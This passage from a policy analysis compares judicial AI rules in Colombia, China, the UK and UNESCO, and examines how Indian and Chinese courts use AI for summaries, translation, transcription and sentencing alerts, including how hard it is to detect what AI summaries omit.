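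This difference is defensible. A witness statement is valuable because it is the witness's own account, and AI can change that account without anyone noticing, whereas a judge has to give reasons that the parties can read and challenge on appeal. The defence is weaker where AI summarised the evidence, because the judge's reasons might not show what the summary left out.

### Colombia's duty to leave a record

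Colombian judges have to disclose when they use AI. The Superior Council of the Judiciary, which administers the country's courts, adopted binding guidelines in December 2024. This followed a survey of court staff and a Constitutional Court ruling, T-323, about a judge who had used ChatGPT. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Colombia* (2026), the guidelines apply to about 38,000 people in 6,500 courts.

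Article 3.6 of the Superior Council of the Judiciary's *Agreement PCSJA24-12243* (2024) sets out the principle that AI must not replace human reasoning. AI may not take over assessing facts, analyzing evidence, interpreting or applying the law, giving reasons or making the decision. Any decision made with the help of AI counts as the judge's own.

The agreement also lists permitted uses, which it divides by the care they require:

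- Clerical uses, such as drafting emails, translating documents and organising a diary, carry only the general duties.
- Research, transcription, extracting information from files and help with procedural orders require detailed review of the output.
- Uses close to the decision require special attention to transparency, accountability and privacy. They include summarising testimony, simulating possible decisions in a specific case and helping with tasks that affect the written reasons.

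The last group also includes help with decisions in standardised, recurring disputes. This is hard to reconcile with Article 8, which bars judges from using AI to assess evidence, make value judgements or solve legal problems. The next clause of Article 8 forbids using AI to apply the law or reach a decision "based exclusively" on its answers, which leaves the same gap as the word "solely" in India's draft. If an AI tool proposes the outcome of a routine pension claim and the judge agrees, the judge could defend this as a permitted use, but the losing party could argue that AI solved a legal problem.

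#### What the judge must check

Under Article 9, judges must verify the "veracity, relevance and sufficiency" of what a tool produces. The sufficiency requirement is unusual. A summary that omits a man's police cases is insufficient even if everything in it is true. To check sufficiency properly, the judge must know what else is in the file.

Judges must also avoid free versions of commercial chatbots. For anything beyond clerical work, they must avoid tools if they can't find out where the training data came from or how the tool works. Few suppliers of commercial chatbots publish detailed lists of their training data, so a strict reading would exclude most of the products judges are likely to try. Yet the Blavatnik School of Government describes 20 Colombian judges testing Microsoft Copilot, and others using ChatGPT and Copilot unofficially for drafting and summaries. The Council is now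 preparing technical standards for approved tools, which may settle what judges must know about a tool before using it.

#### What goes into the record

All use of generative AI for official work must be reported. If it affects a substantive decision, Article 10 requires a detailed statement in the case file or the decision itself. The judge must name the tool, model and supplier, give the date, and confirm that they have read and accepted the terms of use. They must also explain what they used the tool for and how, and include the prompts they typed into it. The judge must set off any text taken from the tool with quotation marks, bold type or some other marking.

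In the bail case, the statement might record that on 3 March the judge asked a named model for a two-page summary of the police file. The prosecution could then ask whether the summary mentioned the letter from the college. Under the agreement, transparency is meant to give the parties full knowledge of the AI results and an effective chance to contest them.

Dates can also be evidence. Colombia's Supreme Court annulled one set of criminal proceedings after discovering that the conviction was drafted and signed before closing arguments. It warned against templates and automated drafting tools that anticipate the outcome. Even if the reasons in such a draft are sound, its date shows that the judge did not wait to hear the arguments. A prompt asking for a draft conviction, if dated before closing arguments, could show an appeal court the same thing.

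#### Who would notice a missing record

The Council's technology unit periodically gathers information about AI use and reports on it, but has no specific duty to inspect case files for missing statements. Staff must share their AI projects with the unit and report suspected malfunctions, but an individual's occasional use of a tool does not count as a project. The details of that use may therefore remain only in the case file.

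The Blavatnik School of Government points out that the guidelines have no sanctions regime of their own. Appeals have provided some enforcement. In late 2025, higher courts set aside two decisions that relied on inaccurate or non-existent precedents, and one of the courts also ordered disciplinary referrals. False citations exposed those decisions, so a judge who used AI without disclosing it but cited only genuine precedents would be much harder to catch.

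### China's right to decline

China's Supreme People's Court set a national policy for AI in the courts in December 2022 with *The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence*. Under the policy, AI may only assist, and judges may treat its output only as reference material. The judge makes the decision and bears responsibility for it, however advanced the technology becomes. Users may choose whether to accept an AI tool's help and may stop using it at any time.

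This right to decline matters because a judge who sees a recommended sentence may find it hard to set the number aside, even if they are allowed to reject it. A judge who declines the tool at the start forms a view without seeing the recommendation. India's draft lets the supervising officer modify or reject an output, which is useful but happens after the officer has seen it.

The policy also presses courts to use AI. It set targets of a competent AI system by 2025 and a better regulated, more effective one by 2030, according to *AI assistance to boost efficiency of judicial sector* (Cao, 2022). Under Article 18, courts must seek funding, get staff fully involved and work towards breakthroughs. A judge whose court president is trying to meet those targets may hesitate to switch the tool off. The right would be stronger if supervisors could not count refusals against a judge. CEPEJ similarly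 advises that judges should not have to justify departing from an AI proposal.

The opinion's oversight measures mainly address the AI systems themselves. In Article 20, the Supreme People's Court calls for ethics committees, ethical and compliance reviews, and security assessments to manage the risks of AI. These could stop a court from adopting a dangerous tool, but they are less suited to finding out whether a judge followed a safe tool's recommendation without thinking about it.

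More recent Chinese statements raise the same concern. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reports that the court's president, Zhang Jun, warned in March 2026 that relying on algorithms could compromise judicial fairness. In May, a group including Shenzhen's intermediate court published *司法领域智能体技术应用指南* (Meng and Liu, 2026), a guide to AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out several steps towards a goal. The guide describes uses for agents in repetitive work such as serving documents and entering data, but warns that they could weaken judges' core powers by taking over work that belongs to the judge.

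AI agents make it harder for judges to use their right to decline AI help. A judge can choose not to use a chatbot, but an agent may have sorted the file and extracted the main facts before the judge first opens the case. To decline its help, the judge would then have to ask someone to prepare the file again.

In 2025, China's Xiamen Maritime Court required lawyers to fully disclose their use of AI and then issued guidelines for everyone taking part in litigation, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. As in the English proposal for witnesses, the information goes to the judge.

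### UNESCO's guidelines and the four texts compared

UNESCO also has guidelines for the use of AI in courts and tribunals. They do not bind any court by themselves, so their effect depends on national authorities. The Blavatnik School of Government calls Colombia the first country to implement them, although it dates UNESCO's text to 2025, after Colombia had adopted its own. Colombia could apparently do this because its Superior Council formed an alliance with UNESCO in October 2024 and drew on principles that UNESCO was still developing. Colombia then added the details needed to apply those principles, such as what a judge must write down and where.

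| Text | Who must be told | What must be logged | Who checks compliance | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK guidance, with the 2026 statement | No general duty to tell the parties. Judges report accidental disclosures of private data to the Judicial Office | The guidance requires no log of a judge's AI use | The judge checks outputs, and a steering group assesses tools | The guidance sets no penalty. Appeals and ordinary conduct rules still apply |
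| Colombia, 2024 | The parties and other interested people | Tool, model, supplier, date, purpose, prompts and the location of any AI text | The judge checks outputs, and the Council's technology unit monitors general use | No dedicated sanctions. Courts may annul a decision or refer a judge for discipline |
| China, 2022 | No specific duty to tell the parties in each case | No set record of a judge's use in each case | Ethics committees and other reviews assess systems | No separate penalty for misuse. The judge remains responsible for the decision |
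| UNESCO | Depends on national rules | Depends on national rules | National authorities | No penalty under the guidelines themselves |

All of these texts leave the judge responsible for the decision, but the parties get a detailed account of how the judge used AI only under Colombia's text. Nobody routinely checks whether that account is complete.

### Should judges have to disclose?

The best argument for mandatory disclosure is that the parties usually know the file well and have a reason to look for mistakes. If the prosecution in the bail case knew that the judge had relied on an AI summary, it could quickly point out the missing letter. Without disclosure, it would see only an order that did not mention the letter, and could not tell whether the judge had thought the letter unimportant or had never seen it.

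Disclosure has to come before the decision to work well. Colombia's rules allow a judge to disclose AI use in the final order, even in a footnote or annex. That may help with an appeal, but an accused person may have to wait for the appeal in custody. Telling both sides about the summary before the hearing would let them correct it while the judge could still take the correction into account.

Disclosed prompts would also help show whether AI assisted the judge or made the decision. Asking AI to shorten a paragraph the judge had already written is very different from asking it whether to grant bail. The second prompt would not prove that the judge followed the answer, but it would give the parties good reason to examine the order closely.

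One objection to requiring disclosure is that judges have never had to explain how they prepared a judgment, including which textbooks they consulted or how much of the draft a clerk wrote. The parties get the reasons and can appeal if the reasons are bad. If the reasons are good, it arguably doesn't matter where they came from. This argument was more persuasive before chatbots made written reasons weaker evidence of a judge's thinking.

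A more practical objection is that judges who disclose their use of AI may be worse off than those who don't. The judge in T-323 was open about using ChatGPT, and the claimant challenged the decision because of it. The Constitutional Court accepted the use but held that the judge should have been more transparent. Another judge could have used the same chatbot, said nothing and avoided the challenge. If disclosure brings a risk of appeal and undisclosed use is hard to detect, some judges will stay silent. A court that counted disclosures would then underestimate how much its judges use AI.

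Mandatory disclosure can also treat trivial and important uses alike. Colombia's agreement permits AI to correct and improve the text of decisions. Since those corrections end up in the decision, Article 10 could require the same detailed record for a grammar fix as for a summary of testimony. One judge in the Copilot trial reported issuing 20 rulings a week. If she used ten prompts per ruling, she would have to record 200 prompts a week, most of which would be of no use to the parties. A lawyer who had read a few dozen of these disclosures might well overlook an important one.

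These objections justify narrowing the duty to disclose, but not removing it. Judges should tell the parties when AI has summarised or translated evidence, suggested a finding, or drafted reasons on a disputed point, because the parties may be able to correct its errors. Judges don't need to disclose using AI to correct spelling or manage their diaries. Colombia already separates uses by how close they are to the decision, so it could keep requiring a full record for the closest uses and require less for the others.

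Encouraging judges to be honest about using AI needs a different fix. An appeal court could make clear that disclosed AI use is not in itself a ground of appeal, and that the appealing party must point to an error or a failure to consider the case independently. Deliberately hiding a use that should have been disclosed could then have more serious consequences.

Courts would still need a way to find undisclosed use. Where judges work through an official account, the court may be able to keep a protected record of their prompts and compare it with the case file if someone complains. The record would not cover a judge's use of a private phone. Letting a court president browse it would also be dangerous, since prompts may reveal a judge's thinking before the decision. Access would have to be limited to a specific complaint or appeal, and someone independent of the judge's own court should control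 it.

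## India's court tools in use

The Supreme Court of India has announced AI tools that read case files, research the law, translate judgments and transcribe hearings. Members of Parliament regularly ask which of these the courts actually use, and the written answers the government has to give are a better guide than the launch announcements. Courts use AI translation and transcription on a large scale, but the best-known tools for helping judges with files and research are still being tested.

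### SUPACE

The most ambitious of these tools is the Supreme Court Portal for Assistance in Court Efficiency (SUPACE). ManCorp Innovation Labs built it, and the Court launched it in April 2021, according to Analytics India Magazine.

SUPACE combines a file viewer, a chatbot, a fact extractor and a word processor. It first converts the case file, usually a set of PDFs, into searchable text. According to the Blavatnik School of Government, the chatbot then gives an overview within minutes and suggests further questions. The fact extractor adds a synopsis of the case.

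Every later stage depends on the text produced in the first. If the software misreads a faint photocopy of a police record, a judge searching for the record may not find it, and the chatbot and synopsis will probably leave it out too.

The Court designed SUPACE to leave decisions to judges, and a former Chief Justice said it would not extend into decision-making. The Ministry of Law and Justice's *Use of AI in Supreme Court Case Management* (2025), a written answer to the upper house of Parliament in March, adds that the Court was neither using nor considering a system to predict outcomes. But writing a synopsis still requires choosing which facts matter, and the software does this before the judge has seen the file.

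The same answer describes SUPACE as experimental. The Court might deploy it after buying graphics processing units, the chips that run most large AI models. Five months later, the Ministry of Law and Justice's *AI in Legal System* (2025) gave the lower house almost the same explanation. In February 2026, nearly five years after SUPACE's launch, the Press Information Bureau's *From Digitisation to Intelligence* (2026), a government background note, still described the tool as experimental and "not yet deployed for regular judicial use".

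Bhaskar, Kumar and colleagues (2025), who wrote the Supreme Court's white paper on AI, say that SUPACE reduces the time judges spend on routine research and document review, but do not mention that the tool was still experimental. Global Voices' *When the judge meets the algorithm* also describes it as making work easier for judges and research staff. Neither the Court nor the government appears to have published any test results, so there is no public evidence of whether SUPACE saves time or how often it misses something important.

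### LegRAA and other tools for judges

The Legal Research Analysis Assistant, or LegRAA, uses generative AI to produce briefs, lists of precedents and summaries arranged by legal issue. It draws on more than 36,000 Supreme Court judgments. The law minister told Parliament on 31 July 2026 that it was still in pilot testing, the news agency IANS reported in *AI Tool for Judges Undergoes Pilot Tests* (2026). Bhaskar and colleagues write that it "is being used", which can also be true because judges in a pilot do use the tool. The IANS report does not give the number of judges involved.

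The Press Information Bureau says LegRAA has no role in recommending outcomes or drafting judgments autonomously. It still has a good deal of influence. In a bail case, a summary focused on whether the accused is likely to flee will lead a judge to different pages from one focused on whether he forged the papers.

Tech Observer reports that, as another safeguard, LegRAA uses only judgments and orders that Indian courts have issued. This should keep out unreliable material from the web, but a language model could still misdescribe a genuine judgment or cite one that a later court overruled.

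Digital Courts 2.1, a case-management platform, was also in pilot testing in July 2026. It includes ASR-SHRUTI, which turns a judge's dictation into text, and PANINI, which translates. Judges can oversee these tools more easily than a research tool, at least when dictating their own orders, because they know what they meant to write.

AI Saransh may matter more than any of these tools. The National Informatics Centre, the government's technology agency, developed it to summarize pleadings, the documents in which each side sets out its case. Bhaskar and colleagues say it is already in use and lets judges quickly understand the points in dispute. They do not say how many courts have it or how anyone checks its summaries, and the ministry's two answers from 2025 don't mention it. If their white paper is right, some judges already learn what a case is about from AI summaries, though no evaluation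 of the summaries' accuracy has been published.

Several links in the white paper's footnotes end in a tag that ChatGPT adds to the addresses it supplies, so someone preparing the paper probably used ChatGPT to find sources. This is reasonable if a person then opens the sources, and the footnotes give the dates when someone visited them. But the tags suggest that people working for the courts already use general chatbots while the official research tools are still being tested.

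Funding announcements reveal little about how courts use AI. The current phase of India's court computerisation programme has a budget of 7,210 crore rupees (72.1 billion). The government has earmarked 53.57 crore of that, less than 1%, for future technologies including AI.

Some announcements go beyond assistance. The Blavatnik School of Government reports government plans for "robo judges" in petty crime and traffic cases, although human judges would still deliver the verdicts. In November 2026, Justice Joymalya Bagchi of the Supreme Court proposed round-the-clock AI courts for divorces by mutual consent (Roy, 2026, *Supreme Court Justice Joymalya Bagchi bats for dedicated AI courts*). He would also transfer applications for early hearings and procedural directions to AI. The Court's own draft regulations, however, would forbid AI from adjudicating without a human in the loop.

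### SUVAS and the translation of judgments

Indian trial courts work largely in regional languages, but the Supreme Court writes in English, so many litigants can't read the judgments that determine their rights. In November 2019, the Court launched the Supreme Court Vidhik Anuvaad Software (SUVAS) to translate judgments into Indian languages.

SUVAS learned from legal texts which words and phrases tend to correspond in two languages. Its developers found that several regional languages had no agreed words for many legal terms, a problem that more training could not easily solve. The Bar Council of India has been working on a common vocabulary.

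Progress was slow at first. In early 2023, more than three years after the launch, the Court's online portal held 34,015 judgments but only 2,283 translations, according to the Supreme Court Observer. The numbers then rose quickly.

| Date | Hindi translations | Translations into other Indian languages |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 2,106 | 177 |
| 2 December 2023 | 21,908 | 9,276 |
| 6 December 2024 | 36,324 | 42,765 |

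The December 2023 figures come from an answer to the Parliament of India, and the 2024 figures come from the Ministry of Law and Justice's *Use of AI for Translation of Judicial Proceedings* (2024). The last total covers 17 languages other than Hindi and averages about 2,500 judgments per language, or 7% of the Hindi number.

The white paper by Bhaskar and colleagues gives a higher figure for the early period, about 36,000 judgments translated into 19 languages "in 2023 alone". This is hard to reconcile with the answer to Parliament, which gave 31,184 translations in 16 languages by early December of that year. The white paper's figure matches a target the Court had set for Hindi.

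High Courts also translate their own judgments. In October 2026 the Allahabad High Court reached 100,000 judgments translated into Hindi with AI assistance, according to LiveLaw's *Allahabad High Court Makes 1 Lakh Judgments Available In Hindi* (2026). None of these figures measures how many of the translations are accurate.

#### Who checks the translations

The Supreme Court pays retired judicial officers, translators and advocates 100 rupees a page to vet AI translations, and committees of judges supervise the programme. A person is supposed to check every page, but an email from the Delhi High Court shows some of the pressure on the people doing this work.

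The email *Seeking willingness from Judicial Officers and Advocates* (Dudeja, 2023) went to Delhi's district judges on 13 September 2023. The Chief Justice wanted about 36,000 judgments in Hindi by 26 November, 74 days later. District judges had three days to find judicial officers and advocates willing to vet the translations. Advocates were preferably to have three years' experience at the bar. The email does not mention testing the vetters' Hindi or translation skills. The courts missed the deadline by a wide margin. If careful reading caused some of the delay, that may be to the vetters' credit.

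Vetters paid a flat rate per page earn the same for a quick skim as for a careful comparison. The Court could check how carefully they work by counting their corrections or by inserting a few deliberate errors into their pages. It does not appear to have published figures for either. Early in the project, ThePrint's *Supreme Court will now translate daily orders and judgments into 9 languages* reported registry officials as saying that they were testing for at least 90% accuracy. This was a target, and it is unclear what it measured. If it meant the share of correct words, a 400-word page with 40 wrong words would pass.

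The Court uses a disclaimer to limit the legal effect of translation mistakes. The Gujarat High Court's website has a Gujarati translation of a 2003 Supreme Court judgment, with a notice that the text is only for the litigant's understanding and that the English version remains authentic. So a mistranslation can't change the judgment, but it can still give a litigant who reads only Gujarati the wrong idea of what the court ordered.

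#### How two errors came to light

The translation of "leave granted" as an approved holiday is the best-documented AI error in an Indian court translation. Justice Viswanathan found it when, out of curiosity, he looked at how his first Supreme Court judgment read in Hindi. He noticed the mistake because he knew what he had written, but courts translate judgments for people who can't read the English. Bar and Bench does not name the tool or report whether a vetter had approved the page.

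In October 2025, two other Supreme Court judges deciding an appeal criticised the English translation of a civil court's judgment for failing to convey the meaning of the original, according to LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Deplores Poor English Translation Of Trial Court Judgment*. LiveLaw does not attribute the translation to AI, and a person may well have produced it. Human translators also make mistakes, so a fair evaluation of SUVAS would have to compare its translations with theirs.

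The second error is more dangerous because appeal judges receive the English translation of a trial record before they decide, and some of them can't read the original. SUVAS can translate into English too, but the paid vetting described to Parliament covers the Supreme Court's own judgments. Those are translated out of English for the public after the court has decided, when a mistake can no longer affect the result.

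Former Chief Justice D.Y. Chandrachud has called for a way for litigants to challenge AI errors, including mistranslations, according to Business Standard's *AI can do boring work, decisions must belong to judges* (2026). For mistranslations, this would help most where a party or lawyer reads both languages, because a litigant who reads only one would need someone else to point out the error.

### Transcription

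Since February 2023, the Supreme Court has used AI to transcribe arguments before its Constitution Benches, the larger panels that hear major constitutional questions. The system, called TERES, displays the text on courtroom screens almost as people speak. Lawyers can see their words and object at once, so the transcript is one of the easier AI outputs to correct. Staff check the final version before the Court publishes it.

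Trial courts also use transcription to record witness testimony, which is more sensitive because the written deposition becomes part of the evidence. If the transcript drops the word "not", "I did not see him" becomes "I did see him", and an appeal judge reading it two years later would have no reason to suspect a mistake. The best time to catch the error is the same day, while the witness can still read and correct the text.

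The Kerala High Court made Adalat AI compulsory for recording witness depositions in its trial courts from 1 November 2025. If the system fails, judges may use only alternatives that the High Court's IT directorate has vetted. By March 2026 a non-profit, also called Adalat AI, had put its tool into more than 4,000 courts in nine states, according to the Blavatnik School of Government. This is the strongest evidence that any AI tool has become part of daily work in India's trial courts.

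Evidence about Adalat AI's effects is much weaker. Some courts report that it has shortened cases by 30% to 50%, but a trial's length also depends on adjournments, absent witnesses and vacant judgeships, which faster typing does not change. Kerala could have tested whether the tool shortens cases by introducing it first in a randomly chosen half of its courts, but it made the tool compulsory everywhere on the same date.

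There appears to be no public, independent measurement of Adalat AI's accuracy, and no publicly documented case of an AI transcription error affecting an Indian trial. The lack of reported errors is only weak evidence that the transcripts are accurate, because finding an error requires comparing the transcript with a recording or with the memory of someone who was there.

### Why omissions are hard to catch

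The Press Information Bureau's note on court AI has a box of key takeaways on its first page that lists SUPACE among the tools through which AI "is supporting courts". Several pages later, the note says that judges do not yet use SUPACE regularly. The statement in the box is defensible, since a tool in testing arguably gives some support. But someone who read only the box would wrongly conclude that judges already use SUPACE regularly, and would have no reason to check.

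A judge would have the same difficulty with a case file. Suppose an AI tool reduces a 400-page bail file to a ten-page summary containing 200 factual statements, each with a reference to a page in the file. The summary leaves out a letter on page 312 from a college stating that it never taught the course on the accused's marksheet.

A judge checks all 200 statements against their references. At one minute each, this takes three hours and 20 minutes, and every statement turns out to be correct. The judge has opened at most 200 different pages, and probably far fewer, since several statements will rely on the same document. At least half of the file remains unopened, including page 312. To be sure of finding the letter, the judge has to read the whole file, which takes more than 13 hours at two minutes a page.

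Spot checks don't help much. If the judge also reads 40 of the 400 pages, chosen at random, the chance of reading page 312 is 10%. If three pages in the file refer to the college's statement, the chance of reading at least one is only about 27%.

Other AI outputs take less work to check. Chandrachud estimates that someone can catch a citation to a non-existent law report in 30 seconds, whereas "a real judgment with an invented paragraph will pass every casual check". To catch the invented paragraph, someone has to open the judgment and look for the passage, which may take several minutes. Translations take more work, because a person who knows both languages has to compare the whole text. At the Supreme Court's rate, vetting a translation of the 400-page file would cost 40,000 rupees.

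| What needs checking | How to check it | Rough cost | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a cited case exists | Look it up in a law report | 30 seconds | An invented passage in a real case |
| A quoted passage | Find it in the judgment | A few minutes | Other passages that point the other way |
| A translation | Compare both texts sentence by sentence | 100 rupees a page | Subtle errors that still read naturally |
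| The statements in a summary | Trace each one to the file | Over three hours in the example | Anything the summary leaves out |
| The omissions from a summary | Read the whole file | Over 13 hours in the example | Whatever the reader overlooks |

A sentence missing from a translation can be found by comparing it with the original, because every sentence should have a counterpart. Omissions from a summary don't stand out in this way, since a summary is supposed to leave out nearly everything. Whether an omission is a mistake depends on the legal question. The college's letter is essential to a bail decision in a forgery case, but would be irrelevant to an application to move the hearing by a week.

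A judge can check a summary for omissions more quickly by searching the case file for facts that ought to be there. In a bail case, these would include other police cases, earlier applications and any sign that a document is not genuine. The search takes minutes and would catch many serious omissions, but only of facts the judge thinks to look for. A search in SUPACE would also rely on the same converted text as the summary, so if the software had failed to convert page 312, the letter on that page would be missing from both.

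Justice Viswanathan has suggested a more promising approach for cases with many facts, in which AI would prepare a statement of undisputed facts and the parties would verify it. That would give the prosecution a chance to add the missing letter. The approach is weaker when the accused has no lawyer, or when a bail hearing is so urgent that neither side has time to read the statement properly.

Courts could also test a summary tool before judges rely on it. Experienced lawyers would read a sample of old files and list the facts a judge would need, without seeing the AI summaries. Comparing the lists with the summaries would show how often the tool left out something important, and in what kinds of case. Reading the files would be expensive, but a court would have to do it only once for each version of a tool and could spread the cost over thousands of cases. No such test appears to be public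 for SUPACE, LegRAA or AI Saransh.

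## China's smart courts in use

Chinese courts received 37.5 million trial and enforcement cases in 2025, 10.8% more than the year before, according to the Supreme People's Court's work report of March 2026. Some of the tools they use to cope, like those in India, organise files and record what people say in hearings. Others influence the decision more directly by showing a judge how courts decided similar cases, and some alert the judge's superiors when a proposed outcome departs from those decisions. The Supreme People's Court's 2022 policy lets judges reject an AI recommendation, but a judge who does so may have to explain it to the people who control their career.

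### Why courts began comparing judgments

A Chinese judgment used to take effect only after a court leader approved it. This gave leaders many chances to interfere, and corruption was widespread. Reforms that began in 2014 ended the approval system and gave judges lifelong responsibility for the quality of their decisions, as Papagianneas explains in *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (2023).

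The Supreme People's Court then worried that unsupervised judges would decide similar cases differently. Some local courts that dropped the approval system early had already run into this problem, according to The Diplomat's *Why Are Chinese Courts Turning to AI?* (2019). The Court decided to supervise judges instead by comparing their judgments with earlier ones, under the slogan "similar judgments for similar cases".

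In the mildest form of comparison, software reads the facts of a case, searches a database for matching judgments and sends them to the judge. A 2020 rule requires judges in certain cases to search for earlier cases with similar facts, issues and law. According to the China Justice Observer, judges then decide whether to follow the cases they find.

In informal conversations reported in The Diplomat, judges who had used the early systems said the recommended cases were often not similar enough to help. Experienced judges saw no need for the recommendations, though newer judges were willing to learn from them. The Diplomat does not give the number of judges, and the software has changed a great deal since 2019. Still, the conversations suggest that judges could easily ignore a poor list of cases, at least when nobody else was monitoring them.

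A better search engine would not settle what makes two cases similar. Suppose a system matches thefts by the value of the goods and the thief's criminal record. It would treat a first offender who stole baby formula like a first offender who stole phones of the same value to sell. A judge might think the difference obvious, but it would not affect the system's list of similar cases or any average calculated from that list.

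### What happens after an alert

Suppose a judge has heard a theft case and enters a proposed sentence of five months. The system finds earlier cases with similar features and compares their sentences with the judge's. The average is ten months, and very few courts went below six, so the system flags the proposed sentence as abnormal.

Courts differ in who receives the warning when software flags a judgment. The 2017 edition of *中国法院信息化发展报告*, an annual report on technology in Chinese courts, describes an automatic warning that reminds the judge to double-check. The judge can then review the file and keep the same decision. The Diplomat describes an "abnormal judgment warning" that some courts were trying out by 2019, mainly for criminal sentences. It goes automatically to the judge's superiors and prompts them to start supervising the case.

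Superiors who get such a warning have rules to follow. The Supreme People's Court tells court leaders to supervise four types of cases: group disputes that could threaten social stability, difficult cases with a large effect on society, cases in which someone has accused the judge of misconduct, and cases that may conflict with an earlier decision of the same court or a higher one. A sentence at half the usual length could well count as such a conflict.

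A national opinion of November 2021, which Papagianneas summarises, sets out what the leader may do next. The leader can:

- ask the judge to report on the case
- read the file or attend the hearing
- ask the judge to reconsider the sentence and report back
- send the case to a meeting of professional judges or to the court's adjudication committee, its highest decision-making body.

The 2015 rules barred leaders from reviewing and issuing judgments in cases they hadn't heard, so the leader can't simply change five months to ten in the judgment. The professional judges' meeting can only give advice.

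The intermediate court in Yibin, a city in Sichuan province, built a platform that court leaders use to supervise cases. It sorts new cases with a decision tree, sends those that need supervision to a leader, and marks their progress with colours. The leader picks a response from a fixed list. The platform records the choice and the reasons for it, as well as any failure to respond. Yibin's rules also let the leader replace the judge "when necessary".

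So the judge in the theft case can keep the five-month sentence, but must be ready to defend it and may be asked to reconsider it. Under rules like Yibin's, the court could also reassign the case to another judge. *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo, 2026) describes deviation alerts that require judges to justify their deviations to court leaders.

### The cost of disagreeing

The rules let the judge choose either sentence, but keeping it at five months takes far more work and carries more risk than changing it to ten. Changing it finishes the case, while a judge who keeps it may have to write a report and attend a meeting, all on the record. In Jiangxi province, higher courts can use data from a similar platform to evaluate judges.

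The court leader is under pressure too. A leader who thinks a five-month sentence is reasonable still receives the alert, and the platform records it if the leader does nothing. Asking the judge for an explanation is the safe response, so an alert can create work for the judge even when nobody involved believes the sentence is wrong.

Lifelong responsibility for their rulings could make judges more independent of their leaders or more reliant on AI. Papagianneas cites research finding that it made judges more willing to resist pressure from their leaders, since they would have to answer for the result. But a judge who will have to answer for a sentence in twenty years may also prefer the one the system recommended, because it is easier to defend. In *AI for China's Courts*, Sprick (2026) suggests that the comfort of having AI "share responsibility" could lead judges to rely on it too much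 in difficult cases.

Supervision has also grown stricter since 2023. In *审判管理的运行体系和制度逻辑*, Fan Chuanming, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, describes how courts have promoted review by leaders (阅核制) and indicators of trial quality. He warns that these measures could undercut the earlier reform and make the hearing matter less. In *被敞视的法官*, he argues that digital systems let superiors watch a case throughout, instead of checking it only before or afterwards. He thinks this encourages judges to follow procedure but can also make their decisions uniform only in form.

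#### What the alerts do to the average

Conformity can also lead to more conformity. Suppose sentences for one type of theft follow a bell curve with an average of ten months and a standard deviation of two months. If the system flags any sentence more than two standard deviations from the average, it will flag those below six months or above fourteen, which are just under 5% of the total.

If every judge who gets an alert gives in and imposes ten months, the standard deviation of the sentences falls to about 1.7 months. If the system then recalculates its limits from these sentences, it will flag anything below about 6.6 months. A judge would then have to explain a sentence of six and a half months, which the system did not flag before, although the law has not changed.

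Not all judges would give in, and real sentences do not follow a neat curve. Courts could also prevent the problem by fixing the limits or by recording the sentence each judge first proposed. But if a system learns only from final sentences, its data cannot show whether judges agree with the average or just no longer challenge it.

#### Do judges actually give in?

Chinese courts do not appear to have published how many alerts they issue or how often judges change a sentence after receiving one. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot measure how strong the pressure is.

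The best indirect evidence comes from Jiangxi, where the platform notifies a judge when a higher court reverses their decision. The judge may agree or object in writing, and the higher judge can defend the reversal in a reply. In a report that Papagianneas analyses, the Jiangxi High Court admits that lower judges were reluctant to object and that higher judges disliked them "talking back". An appeal ruling is a much stronger signal than an automatic alert, but the example shows judges holding back from using a formal right to disagree with their superiors.

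Court leaders also react to records. The rules require them to record any intervention in the case file, but researchers whom Papagianneas cites found that leaders avoided doing so because a record might trigger an investigation. Judges have less power, so they probably pay some attention to what the platform records about them.

Judges in Jiangsu province have also complained of "multiple-choice justice", Luo reports. According to The Decoder, Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, has argued that the technology limits judges' discretion and gives less weight to their experience and training. These few complaints are informed, but they can't show how many judges have changed a sentence they thought was right.

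Papagianneas read official reports on the platforms in Jiangxi and Yibin, along with court rules, news articles and Chinese research, and talked informally with experts. The reports describe model projects that the judiciary had chosen as successes. He therefore shows how the courts want supervision to work, and says he did not examine how judges use the platforms in practice.

### The case for consistency

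Officials make a serious argument that these tools can reduce unequal sentencing. Two people who commit the same theft in the same city should not get five months and fifteen months because they had different judges. Neither would know about the other, so neither could complain, but software that compares thousands of sentences would find the difference at once. Sixth Tone's *Ordering the Courts* adds that checking earlier cases helps judges with hard ones, and that people can plan their lives better when they can predict how a court will rule.

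The second argument is that the platforms can expose corruption, because a judge who takes a bribe to impose an unusually light sentence will stand out. They can also catch leaders, who were a large part of the problem under the old approval system. In Yibin, leaders may not give judges private oral instructions and must supervise them through a platform that keeps a permanent record, which could help a judge under improper pressure.

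An alert is a crude test for corruption, however. It would miss a judge who took a bribe to choose seven months when the usual range was six to fourteen, and it would flag an honest judge who gave five months to someone who stole to feed a child. Supervisors can use alerts to decide which cases to check, but they still have to read the files to distinguish corruption from honest leniency.

The comparison also depends on the quality of the data. In *Automating Fairness?*, Stern, Liebman and colleagues (2021) trace how Chinese courts came to publish tens of millions of judgments and use them to monitor judges. They find that the data are incomplete and the algorithms often untested, and they warn that the technology could reduce judges' authority. Their article is better evidence of how the courts adopted these tools than of how the tools affected individual sentences. It still weakens the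 official case, because an average calculated from an incomplete set of judgments may not reflect what courts usually do.

Courts could keep most of the benefit of the alerts while putting less pressure on judges to follow the software. If leaders also reviewed a random sample of sentences that triggered no alert, being asked for an explanation would no longer be a penalty for disagreeing with the software. Leaders would also find some of the mistakes that judges make by following it. Courts could also publish how often leaders accept judges' explanations. If judges knew that leaders accepted most explanations, they would have less reason to defer to the software.

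### Shanghai's "206" system

In the theft example, the judge chose a sentence before the system responded. Shanghai's "206" system can supply a number before the case reaches a judge.

The system assists with police cases as they move through prosecution and the courts, from detention decisions to sentencing recommendations. It mainly recommends similar cases. Wu and Lin (2026), in *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, report that it recommends sentences using more than 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven them. Wu and Lin expect Shanghai to use it in all criminal cases.

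Prosecutors can use the prediction in negotiations. In 87% of Chinese criminal cases, the accused admits guilt in return for leniency. Wu and Lin describe how a prosecutor might tell the accused that the system predicts three to five years, and offer to recommend the lower end in return for a guilty plea. If the accused agrees, the judge receives a three-year recommendation that both sides have accepted. The judge can refuse it, but the software has already influenced the range of sentences they negotiated over.

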